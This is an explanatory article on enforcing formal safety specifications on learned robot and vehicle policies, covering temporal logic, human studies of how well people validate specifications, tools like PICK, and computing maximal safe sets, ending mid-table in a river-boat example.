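# Clear specifications and verified safety: enforcing formal rules on learned policies

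## Three claims that are easily confused: a clear goal, obedient behaviour and a safe outcome

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward. The result can fly a drone or steer a car, but it is usually a large neural network, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it will do next. Formal methods are mathematical techniques that engineers use to state exactly what a system may do and then prove that it does nothing else. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, researchers began to combine the two in 2018. In this approach, a learned component proposes actions, and a separate component blocks those that would break a written rule. Engineers derive the second component from the rule and a model of the surroundings.

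*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), describes combining formal methods with robot learning as a way to make learned controllers "transparent, reliable, and trustworthy". These are different properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### The working vocabulary

A *policy* is a function that takes in what a system observes and returns an action. A car's policy might take in a camera image and a speed and return "brake", "coast" or "accelerate". A *planner* chooses its action by searching. It uses a model of what each action does to compare sequences of actions, and returns the start of the best one. If a car is approaching a stopped lorry, its planner might predict that coasting for two more seconds would end in a collision, and so return "brake". A planner also turns observations into actions,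 so *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) writes its planner as a policy. A planner differs in that the quality of its choices is limited by the quality of its model.

The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. In the review's running example, a drone flies over a grid of city blocks in a crosswind. If it chooses "north" in a certain cell, it reaches the next cell with probability *p*, and the wind carries it into a building with probability 1 − *p*. The model doesn't specify which actions the drone will choose. Once a policy specifies them, the wind is the only remaining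 source of uncertainty, and a computer can calculate the probability of a crash.

*World model* is the wider term. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper, define it as a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the world outside it. For a braking car, two equations may do:

v′ = v − b·Δt  and  d′ = d − v·Δt

Here v is the speed, d the distance to the obstacle, Δt a short time step, and b the braking strength, which somebody has to measure or guess. Roboticists also use "world model" for a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what comes next, and Mootz and colleagues work with one of these. A proof can rest on either kind of model, though engineers can inspect two equations much more easily than a network.

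*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines a *specification* as "a precise expression of what is required, preferred, and prohibited". In the simplest case, a specification sorts behaviours, which are sequences of states, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, "The car never touches the obstacle" accepts every sequence in which the distance d between them stays above zero.

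*Temporal logic* is a compact notation for such rules. Linear temporal logic, which dates from 1977, takes statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and adds operators for time. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually", so G(d > 0) requires the car to keep clear of the obstacle at every moment, and F(parked) requires it to park at some moment. Either operator can be written using the other, because a statement always holds exactly when its opposite never happens. Gφ is therefore the same as ¬F¬φ, where φ stands for any statement and ¬ means "not". The order of the operators matters. GF(kitchen) requires a robot to keep returning to the kitchen for ever, while FG(kitchen) requires it eventually to stay there for good. Signal temporal logic, a later relative, adds measured quantities and time windows, so an engineer can require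 the gap to stay above two metres for the next thirty seconds.

G(d > 0) is a *safety* property, which in this literature means that something bad never happens. A finite record of behaviour that ends in a crash proves a breach. F(parked) is a *liveness* property, which means that something good must eventually happen. The car might still park however long it has been circling, so no finite record can prove a breach. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property like this into a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* classes "Reach the target within thirty minutes" as a safety property, even though it sounds like a goal, because thirty minutes without reaching the target proves a breach.

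"Safety" has a narrower meaning in formal methods than in everyday use. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies G(d > 0), and the "bad thing" that a safety property rules out may be as minor as a late parcel. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not use "safety" in the strict formal-methods sense.

### Three claims about one car

Take a car that approaches a stopped obstacle under the rule G(d > 0). Someone who calls this arrangement safe may have any of these claims in mind:

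1. *Clarity.* The people who answer for the car understand the specification. They can tell which behaviours it permits and which it rules out.
2. *Compliance.* Within a stated model M, every behaviour that the policy π can produce satisfies the specification φ. Logicians write this M^π ⊨ φ. Where chance plays a part, the claim often becomes a bound: the probability of a violation is at most some small ε.
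3. *Outcome.* A system that complies in the model keeps people safe in the world.

A policy can break a rule that is perfectly clear. Suppose the manufacturer prints the rule in the manual and trains the policy with a penalty for each collision. Every reader understands the rule, but no part of the car checks the policy's actions against it. The penalties make collisions rarer. According to the review of shields, however, they don't guarantee that the trained agent will never choose an unsafe action, even when it acts on the best knowledge it has.

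A system can also comply, or nearly comply, with a rule that isn't clear. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) simulated a vehicle that has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre, and they described the forbidden region in two ways. One description is a formula, x² + y² < 0.5², which is easy to check. The other is a small neural network, trained on labelled images, that classifies a compressed summary of the vehicle's observations (544 numbers) as "failure" or "no failure". A filter steers the vehicle away from whatever the network classifies as failure, so the rule it enforces is whatever the network learned. Nakamura and colleagues write that even perfect computation could only guarantee that the robot would try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". They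 had a good reason to give up the formula, because their real target was a robot arm that must not spill sweets from an open bag, and nobody knows how to write that rule as a distance.

The enforcement of a rule can also be opaque, even when the rule itself is readable. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study shields, which are filters that list the permitted actions for each state of a finite model. Engineers usually store a shield as a large lookup table. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. The shield blocks the agent from keeping its speed, but the table doesn't record why. Rieder and colleagues judge such tables almost as hard to understand as the learned policy. They compute small decision trees that supply the reason, which in this example is that only braking is safe at less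 than five metres.

A car can still crash when everyone understands its rule, G(d > 0), a filter enforces it, and a computer has checked the proof. Suppose the proof assumes that the brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s every second, but the road is wet and they manage only 4. A car that waits until the last moment the proof allows now needs twice the distance to stop, and it hits the obstacle. The proof contains no error, but its assumption about the brakes is false on this road.

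The car can even obey the rule in the real world and still get somebody hurt. For example, it might stop an arm's length from the obstacle, so the distance d never reaches zero, but brake so abruptly that the lorry behind hits it.

All of this fits on one line if one thinks in sets of behaviours, with ⊆ for "is contained in":

what the car does in the world ⊆ what it can do in the model ⊆ what the specification permits ⊆ what people would accept

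If all three containments hold, people are safe. A proof of compliance establishes only the middle one. The wet road breaks the left one, and the lorry behind breaks the right one. Dalrymple and colleagues address the left one when they ask that a world model should, where feasible, "conservatively" overstate what could happen. A model in which the braking strength may lie anywhere between four and nine still contains the car on the wet road, but it makes the car brake earlier than it usually needs to. A clear rule matters mostly for the right containment, because people cannot compare a rule with what they would accept unless they know what the rule permits.

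### Verification and validation

Engineers have older names for part of this. *Verification* shows that a system satisfies its specification, and *validation* establishes that the specification is what its users need. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) takes the distinction from the standards of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. It quotes the 1998 edition, in which validation determines whether a product "solves the right problems" and meets its intended use and its users' needs. The current edition, standard 1012 (IEEE, 2025), still separates conforming to requirements from satisfying intended use and user needs.

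An older edition, IEEE's *Software Verification and Validation* (2004), includes "correctly model physical laws" and "use the proper system assumptions" among its examples of solving the right problem. On that reading, validation covers the braking strength as well as the rule. Writers on temporal logic mostly have only the rule in mind, so it helps to say each time whether one is validating the specification or the model. Manganaris and colleagues use "validation" differently, for checks weaker than proof, such as falsification, which is a search for an input that makes the system break its specification.

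Under Hurley and colleagues' test, a specification is invalid if anyone can find a behaviour that meets it but violates the user's intent. A single example is enough to refute a specification, but confirming that it is valid means accounting for every behaviour it permits. A specification that no behaviour can satisfy passes the test trivially, so *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) also counted impossible specifications as invalid in its own study.

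Hurley and colleagues complain that validation gets far less research than verification. To explain why this is a mistake, they quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Her remark is about software in general, and the proportion could be different for learned policies, which may well fail to comply with their requirements in ways a careful programmer would have avoided. It is still a strong reason to distrust any safety argument that only proves a policy meets its specification.

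### Three things called interpretability

The word "interpretable" also makes these claims easy to confuse. In its weakest sense, it means that people know what a rule's symbols stand for and can translate the formula into English. Siu and colleagues suspect that authors in formal methods mostly mean this, that the quantities in a formula have meanings attached and the formula is not too long. G(d > 0) easily meets this standard, unlike a neural network with a million unnamed parameters.

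Predicting everything a rule permits is much harder, as specialists' own textbook examples show. Tumova and colleagues want an office robot to stay off an epoxy floor, but they write part of the rule as ¬G(epoxy) instead of G(¬epoxy). By their own definitions, ¬G(epoxy) means "the robot is not always on the epoxy", so a robot that leaves the floor even once satisfies it. Manganaris and colleagues want a robot never to enter a conference room while it is occupied, but their formula lacks a pair of brackets. Under the usual convention, "always" applies only to the statement right after it, so a robot that starts elsewhere may later enter an occupied conference room. Both errors are almost certainly slips of the pen, and both papers state the rule correctly in English beside the formula. But a reader can know every symbol in these formulas and still miss what they permit. Hurley and colleagues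 say that validation takes a strong ability to predict behaviour, and experiments with human readers have so far been discouraging.

Predicting what this particular policy will do is a separate matter from understanding the rule. In the notation of Rieder and colleagues, a shield maps each state to a set of allowed actions, while a deterministic policy maps each state to a single action. The rule G(d > 0) allows the car to stop fifty metres short, creep forward at walking pace, or pull up with a centimetre to spare. A passenger who understood the rule completely could not tell which of these the car would do, while a commuter who had ridden in it every day for a year probably could, even without having seen the rule.

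### What people must trust once a filter enforces the rule

Enforcement changes which of these kinds of understanding is needed for safety. Mootz and colleagues describe a typical filter. Let C be a region of states from which a simple *backup policy* is sure to prevent failure. When the learned policy proposes an action, the filter uses the model to work out the next state. If that state is in C, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup policy. A car that starts in C stays there because both the approved actions and the backup policy keep it there. This is true however the learned policy chooses its actions, even if it chooses them at random, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues can say that a guarantee holds even if the AI system "remains uninterpretable".

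The need for trust moves to the specification, the model, the code that computes C and carries out the switch, and whatever tells the filter which state the car is in. A shield can keep a system out of every state that the model labels "collision", but it cannot make a camera recognise a pedestrian. The problem is worse for filters that work on a learned summary of the camera image. Mootz and colleagues point out that a safe and an unsafe situation can end up with the same summary, so the filter has to treat them alike, and that a certificate for the summary "does not automatically certify the true system".

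How good the exchange is depends on how much easier these parts are to check than the policy was. By that measure, the unreadable lookup table is less worrying than it looks. If a well-tested program computed it from a short rule and a model that people have examined, they can check those instead of the table, much as programmers rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces. The decision trees then help the operator, but the guarantee does not depend on them. The learned failure region of Nakamura and colleagues was not computed from a short rule that people could examine. They can examine only the labelled images and the network's performance on new ones, so the case for trusting it has to be largely statistical.

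Enforcing a rule also makes the policy's opacity irrelevant only for the behaviour that the rule covers. A filter for G(d > 0) does not check whether the car ever arrives, how rough the ride is, or what happens to the lorry behind. Those outcomes still depend on the learned policy, which is as hard to interpret as before.

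## Whether people can tell what a formal specification permits

With a safety filter, people don't have to understand the learned policy, at least for the behaviour the rule covers, but somebody still has to understand the rule. Many researchers in formal methods treat this as the easy part, and their papers often call formal specifications "interpretable" or "transparent" because every symbol has a meaning.

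Siu and colleagues counted how many papers that call formal specifications interpretable offer evidence for the claim. They searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly articles, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". The search returned 38 papers, and 25 of them claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research in support of their approach, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors. The sample is small and comes from a single database, but that would not easily account for the complete absence of such tests.

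### One wrong number in a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) has a short grammar. The smallest formula is a predicate μ of the form f(x(t)) > a, which means that some quantity computed from the signal x at time t exceeds a threshold a. Larger formulas grow out of smaller ones:

φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | G_I φ | F_I φ | φ U_I φ

The vertical bars separate the ways to build a formula, ∧ means "and", and I is a time window [a, b]. Read at time t, the three temporal operators work as follows:

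- G_[a,b] φ holds if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- F_[a,b] φ holds if φ is true at some moment in that window.
- φ U_[a,b] ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ is true at some moment in the window and φ is true at every moment from t up to then.

Hurley and colleagues' definition of "until" has the two formulas swapped. The mistake is harmless because their experiment used only G and F, but it is another example of specialists missing an error even though they know every symbol involved.

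Their experiment used a simple game that makes a good test case. A robot moves around a grid. It wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one cell of an opponent, and the opponents never move. Let g be the robot's distance from the goal and r its distance from the nearest opponent, both in cells. A designer might write:

A = F_[0,30](g < 1) ∧ G_[0,30](r > 1)

In English, the robot reaches the goal within 30 steps and stays more than one cell from opponents during steps 0 to 30. Every path that satisfies A wins the game. Now change one number:

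B = F_[0,30](g < 1) ∧ G_[0,20](r > 1)

B permits an opponent to catch the robot, though it too translates smoothly into English and looks like a sensible rule about reaching a goal and avoiding opponents. Suppose the robot waits in an empty corner for twenty steps, sets off, is caught by an opponent as it brushes past at step 25, and arrives at the goal at step 29. This path satisfies B because the robot reaches the goal in time and keeps its distance during steps 0 to 20, after which B places no limit on r.

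Whether B is a good rule depends on the map as well as the formula. On a map without opponents, B is valid because every path that satisfies it wins. If an opponent stands right beside the goal, no path can satisfy A, and the only paths that satisfy B arrive after step 20 and lose. The reader has to consider the formula and the map together and check that no losing path satisfies the formula. A computer could do this by searching for such a path, but it would need a second formula that defines losing. Hurley and colleagues could have written one for their game, but they used winning as a stand-in for wishes that nobody can easily write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". For those wishes, a person has to check the formula.

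### Two experiments with robot games

Siu and colleagues gave this kind of task to 62 adults. They recruited from a pool of volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote to formal-methods research groups to find specialists. In their version, a blue team has to fetch a flag and carry it home while avoiding red players who stand still. After a tutorial and some practice questions with feedback, each participant worked through 30 cases from a stock of 60. A case consisted of a map and a specification for the blue team's plans, and the participant had to choose one of three answers:

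- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performer earned another $25.

The researchers presented the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text with every symbol translated, and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. This suggests that unfamiliar notation was not the main obstacle.

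Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. On average, random guessing would score about 33%, and always answering "valid" would score 50% because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to make the more dangerous error, which was to approve specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. They were wrong more often than right on those specifications, though right more often than wrong on valid ones, and both differences were large (1.12 and 0.82 standard deviations, respectively). Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop once they find it. A reader who did that with formula B would find a sensible route to the goal that satisfies the formula, and would approve the formula even though it also lets the robot get caught.

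Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (the rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match), but scores varied widely among the 13 who called themselves familiar. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Unfamiliar participants were very slightly more confident when they were right. Familiar participants were highly confident throughout, with no significant difference between their right and wrong answers, so an organisation would have learned very little by asking its specialists how sure they were about a specification.

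Hurley and colleagues, a team that includes Siu, then tried to teach people to do better through active learning, an idea from education research in which students learn by doing a task and thinking about what they are doing. Their 55 participants each judged ten pairs of specification and map, this time with only two answers, valid or invalid. A control group answered without drawing anything. A second group had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before they could answer "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program checked each path against the specification and rejected those that broke it. Four further participants thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers analysed them separately.

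The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. The overall score was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

The paths participants drew help explain why the extra work achieved so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, so many participants had misread the formula. But people who read it correctly did not always judge it correctly. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied it. Three winning paths show that winning is possible, but the specification is still invalid if it allows a fourth path that loses. Hurley and colleagues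 think that drawing examples may have fixed people's attention on too small a part of what the formula allows. One participant found a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Someone who reads formula B this way has a good chance of noticing the last ten steps.

The rise from 45% to 65% is not good evidence of progress. The earlier study offered three options, so chance was 33%, while the later one offered two, so chance was 50%. Participants therefore beat chance by about 12 points in the first study and 15 in the second. In the earlier study, participants who recognised a bad specification but picked the wrong reason got no credit, and this could not happen in the later one. The later specifications were also longer (43 to 97 symbols, against 17 to 49), and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight participants who had evidently given up. Most importantly,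 their control group scored 62% without the new teaching.

The later study, unlike the earlier one, found no significant difference in people's accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. The bias towards approval is therefore less certain than the low accuracy, although Siu and colleagues also found signs of it in other researchers' data.

### What people get wrong when they read and write temporal logic

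The robot games measure whether people reach the right verdict, but not which part of the logic misled them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied what misleads people about linear temporal logic (LTL), the older logic without time windows, in *Little Tricky Logic*. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, though some of the audience knew the logic.

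They ran four rounds of surveys, with 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. From the second round on, participants put formulas into English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether a formula accepted a particular *trace*, a state-by-state record of one behaviour. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested more groups, including researchers connected with a symposium on a variant of LTL for behaviours that end. The first three rows below come from the original study and the rest from the follow-up.

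| Share of wrong answers | Judging one trace | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, second round | no total given | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers | no total given | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, thinking aloud | no total given | 24% | 47% |
| Symposium researchers | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same course, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

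The groups answered different questions, so comparisons between rows are rough. Within each row, writing was harder than reading, and judging a single trace was easiest in the rows that have a figure for it.

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always", written G. For example, the rule that whenever the red light is on, the blue light must be on then or later is written G(red → F(blue)), where the arrow means "if … then" and F means "now or later". Without the G, the rule covers only a red light that is on at the first moment. If the red light is off then, the formula is satisfied whatever the lights do afterwards. A safety rule with this mistake can look almost right but does not protect against anything that starts after the first moment.

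"Until" causes a different problem because its meaning in LTL differs from its meaning in English. A child who is told "no biscuits until your homework is done" can follow the rule by never doing the homework and never having a biscuit. In LTL, however, "x until y" also requires that y eventually happens. Half of the students in the second round missed this, as did nine of the eleven who thought aloud and two of the researchers. Other participants assumed that x must stop when y begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides, shows why people might assume this. If a robot's motor is on until the robot reaches its destination, most people would expect the motor to stop there, but the formula allows it to keep running.

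A correct translation into English can hide these errors. Greenman and colleagues point out that "red is on until green is on" is an acceptable translation of "red U green", but it doesn't show what the translator thinks "until" means. Rule-based automatic translation can also be unclear. The online tutor described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) turns formulas into English using *specification patterns*, which are common rule shapes with ready-made wording. It translates G(α → F(β)) clearly, as "whenever α holds, eventually β will hold". But it translates formulas that fit no pattern literally, so F(n → G(z)) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues admit is confusing.

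Older research on Z, a formal notation for specifying software, had similar results. Siu and colleagues summarise experiments from the 1990s in which Vinter and others tested computer scientists trained in Z. These specialists often interpreted specifications as they would everyday language. For example, they treated a case as relevant because its wording matched a rule's, even where the rule did not apply. They also reasoned less strictly when a specification mentioned familiar real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people to read the notation but not to interpret it correctly. A later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reached a more positive conclusion about students in a specification course, who were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% of the time about logical implications, and 63% of the time about incomplete operations.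 The students did best on the meaning of symbols, which is the only kind of understanding that the usual claim of interpretability supports.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

Siu and colleagues want researchers to stop claiming that formal specifications are inherently interpretable. Their evidence comes from grid games such as capture the flag, and a critic could object that real engineers know their machines and have a sense of what usually goes wrong. Siu and colleagues accept this and decline to predict how well people would check a real robot. Hurley and colleagues answer that they needed a game to have an objectively right answer, and that people who cannot check such a simple intention will probably do worse with a harder one. This prediction is plausible but unproven, since an expert's knowledge of brakes and road surfaces might make up for the extra difficulty. In the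 Z experiments, however, familiar subject matter made people's reasoning worse, which is some reason for caution about relying on such knowledge.

Most of the participants were also novices. Siu and colleagues chose them because most people who use robots will have no training in logic. That reason holds for whether ordinary users can check a household robot's rules, but it is weaker for a car or an aircraft, where the manufacturer can hire specialists. The evidence on specialists is thin, since only 13 people in the first experiment and 7 in the second rated their familiarity above the midpoint of the scale. Siu and colleagues concede that even specialists rarely practise this task, and people trained in auditing might be better at it. Still, in Greenman and colleagues' survey, researchers who already knew LTL got 28% of their formulas wrong, even though the formulas were short and described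 only three coloured lights.

Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that a single session may be too short for active learning to work, since most studies that found strong effects lasted a semester or longer. There is some evidence that teaching can help a lot. In the follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, one class of final-year and master's students in Britain answered 92% of the questions about ordinary LTL correctly on homework after a lecture. The questions covered single traces and short formulas, so they don't show whether such students could also rule out every bad behaviour that a long specification permits.

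Neither experiment compared a formal specification with another kind of description, such as a page of ordinary instructions or a set of recorded drives, and their conclusions don't mention this gap. Siu's three formats all presented the same formulas. The results therefore show that people read formulas badly, but they don't show whether people would understand other descriptions better. A computer can also search through everything a formula permits, which is an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure.

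That advantage matters for the most serious objection, that the task was unreasonably hard because it required people to foresee every consequence of a rule. Hurley and colleagues agree that this is an especially heavy demand. Validation does require it, since one overlooked behaviour is enough to make a specification invalid, but people do not have to do it unaided.

### Showing people cases instead of formulas

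People are fairly good at judging one concrete behaviour but poor at surveying all the behaviours a formula allows. A computer can do that survey but has no way to determine which behaviours people want, which suggests having the computer find telling cases for a person to judge. Almost anybody would object if shown an animation of an opponent catching the robot at step 25, which formula B allows. The difficulty is getting the computer to pick that case out of the enormous number that B allows.

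Hurley and colleagues suggest using STL's *robustness*, a number that measures the margin by which a path satisfies a formula. A computer could display a varied set of paths that barely pass, on the theory that these are the edge cases. This would help with a threshold that is slightly too low, but it could easily miss the trap in B. For the safety half of B, robustness is the smallest value of r − 1 during steps 0 to 20. A robot that hides far from everyone during those steps and then gets caught scores very well, because this half of the formula doesn't cover anything after step 20.

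Another method is to compare formulas with each other. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK for people who ask a language model to write a formula from an English description. It works in four steps:

1. The tool collects several candidate formulas for the same description, for example by asking the model repeatedly or by altering one formula in ways that reflect known misconceptions.
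2. It computes the behaviours on which the candidates disagree. For candidates A and B, these are the behaviours that A accepts and B rejects, and those that B accepts and A rejects.
3. It shows the user two concrete cases at a time, usually from these areas of disagreement, and asks whether each should count as acceptable.
4. It drops a candidate once two of the user's answers contradict it, so that a single slip does not decide the matter, and repeats until one candidate or none is left.

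Prasad and colleagues built PICK for LTL, access-control policies and regular expressions (patterns that describe strings of text). The same procedure would work well on the two robot formulas. Every path that satisfies A also satisfies B, so the only disagreements are paths that B accepts and A rejects. On each of these paths, the robot reaches the goal in time but comes too close to an opponent between steps 21 and 30. The tool would have to show the user one of these paths, including the capture.

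To test PICK on LTL, the researchers recruited 50 people online without requiring any knowledge of temporal logic. The participants never saw a formula and instead classified traces of coloured lights for three problems from the earlier surveys. The candidate formulas were correct and incorrect ones that trained people had written in those surveys. The novices got the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people in the two earlier studies. This is encouraging, but the comparison is uneven because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices had a hidden list of three to nine candidates that included a correct one. The novices' advantage was statistically clear on only one of the three problems. The method also took some effort, as the novices classified a median of 13, 10 and 8 traces for the three problems, according to the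 slides by Prasad and colleagues.

The experiments on regular expressions and access control give better evidence, because they included control groups who chose from the same candidates by reading them. Two other groups used PICK, one with the candidates visible and one without. Both scored higher than the control group on all seven problems, and on five of these the difference was statistically significant for at least one PICK group. For a policy about who may edit financial records, accuracy was 40% in the control group and 66% and 70% in the PICK groups. One problem, about calendar dates, had no correct candidate, so the right response was to reject the whole list. Only 26% of the control group did so, compared with 70% and 66% of the PICK groups. The two PICK groups did not differ significantly, so being able to read the candidates while judging the cases seems to have added little.

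Other recent tools use concrete cases to explain mistakes. When a learner picks the wrong formula in the online tutor of Prasad and colleagues, the tutor displays a trace that shows why the choice is wrong. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 of its questions, 23% of them incorrectly, and the forgotten "always" was again the most common misconception. But a trace may not be enough to explain a mistake. In *Computer Says No*, Wickström (2025) discusses Quickstrom, which tests web applications against LTL formulas. When a test fails, the developer may get a trace but still has to compare it with the formula to work out what went wrong. Wickström argues for error messages that give the reason. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn that people who label examples for a programming tool often make errors, and propose multiple-choice questions about a program's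 behaviour instead.

People also need cases small enough to take in. Unlike a trace of three lights, a minute of motorway traffic does not fit on a screen. A tool that compares candidate formulas can reveal a mistake only if at least one candidate does not contain it. If every formula stops protecting the robot at step 20, they all permit the capture at step 25, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. Adding variations based on known misconceptions would not help in this case, because the catalogue of misconceptions comes from LTL, which has no time windows.

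## What makes an action safe: the set of states from which failure can still be avoided

Suppose people have checked that the car's rule, G(d > 0), is the right one. A program that enforces this rule has to judge the policy's proposed actions several times a second. For each action, it has to check whether the car will still have some way to avoid a collision for ever afterwards. Checking only whether the action leads straight to a collision would be too late. For example, a car 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) won't hit it in the next half second, whatever the car does. But if its brakes can take only 5 m/s off its speed every second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even under full braking.

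### Failure sets, safe sets and safe actions

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, make this precise for a Markov decision process with a set of states S and a set of actions A. They start from a margin function g, which gives each state a number that is negative if the state counts as a failure. The *failure set* is

F = {s ∈ S : g(s) < 0}

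For the car, a state is a pair (d, v) of distance and speed, and the simplest margin is g = d. This convention allows a gap of exactly zero, whereas G(d > 0) requires the gap to stay positive.

A set of states Ω is *controlled-invariant* if some policy can keep a system that starts in Ω there forever. For every state s in Ω and every action a that this policy might choose, all possible next states, meaning those with a probability above zero, must also lie in Ω. Oh and colleagues write the set of possible next states as supp P(· | s, a). The states in which the car stands still, clear of the obstacle, form a controlled-invariant set because a parked car can stay parked. The set of all states in which the car is between 0 and 100 metres away is not controlled-invariant, because it includes a car 30 metres away travelling at 20 m/s, which is too close to stop in time.

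The *maximal safe set* Ω* is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. There is only one, because two controlled-invariant sets always combine into another: the system can follow the policy that belongs to whichever set it is in. The *safe actions* in a state s of Ω* are those that cannot lead out of it:

A_safe(s) = {a ∈ A : supp P(· | s, a) ⊆ Ω*}

An action is unsafe if it has any chance, however small, of leading out of Ω*. For example, an action that keeps a drone inside Ω* only in calm air is unsafe even if the chance of a gust carrying the drone out is one in a million.

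Oh and colleagues prove that no standard looser than this one rules out failure. Suppose a policy whose choices depend only on the current state could avoid failure with certainty from some state outside Ω*. The set of all states from which it can do so is controlled-invariant, because from any of them the policy must always reach another state in the set, or failure would have been possible from the start. Adding this set to Ω* would produce a larger safe set, which contradicts the definition of Ω* as the largest. Every such policy therefore runs some risk of failure from any state outside Ω*.

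### The braking car

A car at speed v that brakes at a rate b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. The maximal safe set is therefore every state with

d ≥ v²/(2b)

With b = 5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 400/10 = 40 metres. Now put that car 50 metres from the obstacle and let it choose a new action every half second:

| Action for the next 0.5 s | Distance afterwards | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Distance to spare |
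|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40.625 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.625 m | 10 m |
| Coast | 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 0 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 39.75 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | −4.35 m |

Coasting is barely safe. Accelerating makes a collision at 6.6 m/s or more unavoidable, although it is still seconds away. The safe actions range from full braking to coasting, but if the car coasts, only full braking is safe at the next step. A program that checked for collisions only half a second ahead would approve all three actions. It would let the car coast to within 10 metres, where full braking could only reduce the impact speed to 17 m/s.

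A safe set depends on the model used to compute it. In the table, speed falls smoothly and the stopping distance is 40 metres. The two equations given earlier for a braking car hold the speed constant during each time step. With half-second steps, they give a stopping distance of 45 metres, which makes coasting unsafe.

States that break no rule yet but make failure unavoidable can be very common. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, simulated a four-rotor drone that had to fly through a gate without exceeding strict speed limits. From random starting states, their controller succeeded only 4.8% of the time. They attribute this mostly to gravity, which in most of those states pulls the drone past its vertical speed limit whatever the rotors do.

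### Finding the safe set by deletion

When a model has finitely many states, a short algorithm finds Ω* exactly. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) describes the idea, which amounts to three steps:

1. Start with all the states outside F.
2. Delete every state in which each available action has at least one possible successor outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

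After i rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the system can be guaranteed to avoid failure for at least i steps. The process ends because the number of states to delete is finite. Each remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the set.

Imagine a boat on a stretch of river divided into six cells, with a waterfall in cell 6. The crew can row upstream or drift, and the current is stronger near the fall:

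| Cell | Possible next cells if the crew rows | Next cell if the boat drifts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | stays |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 | stays |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 4 | stays |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | 5 | deleted in round 2 |
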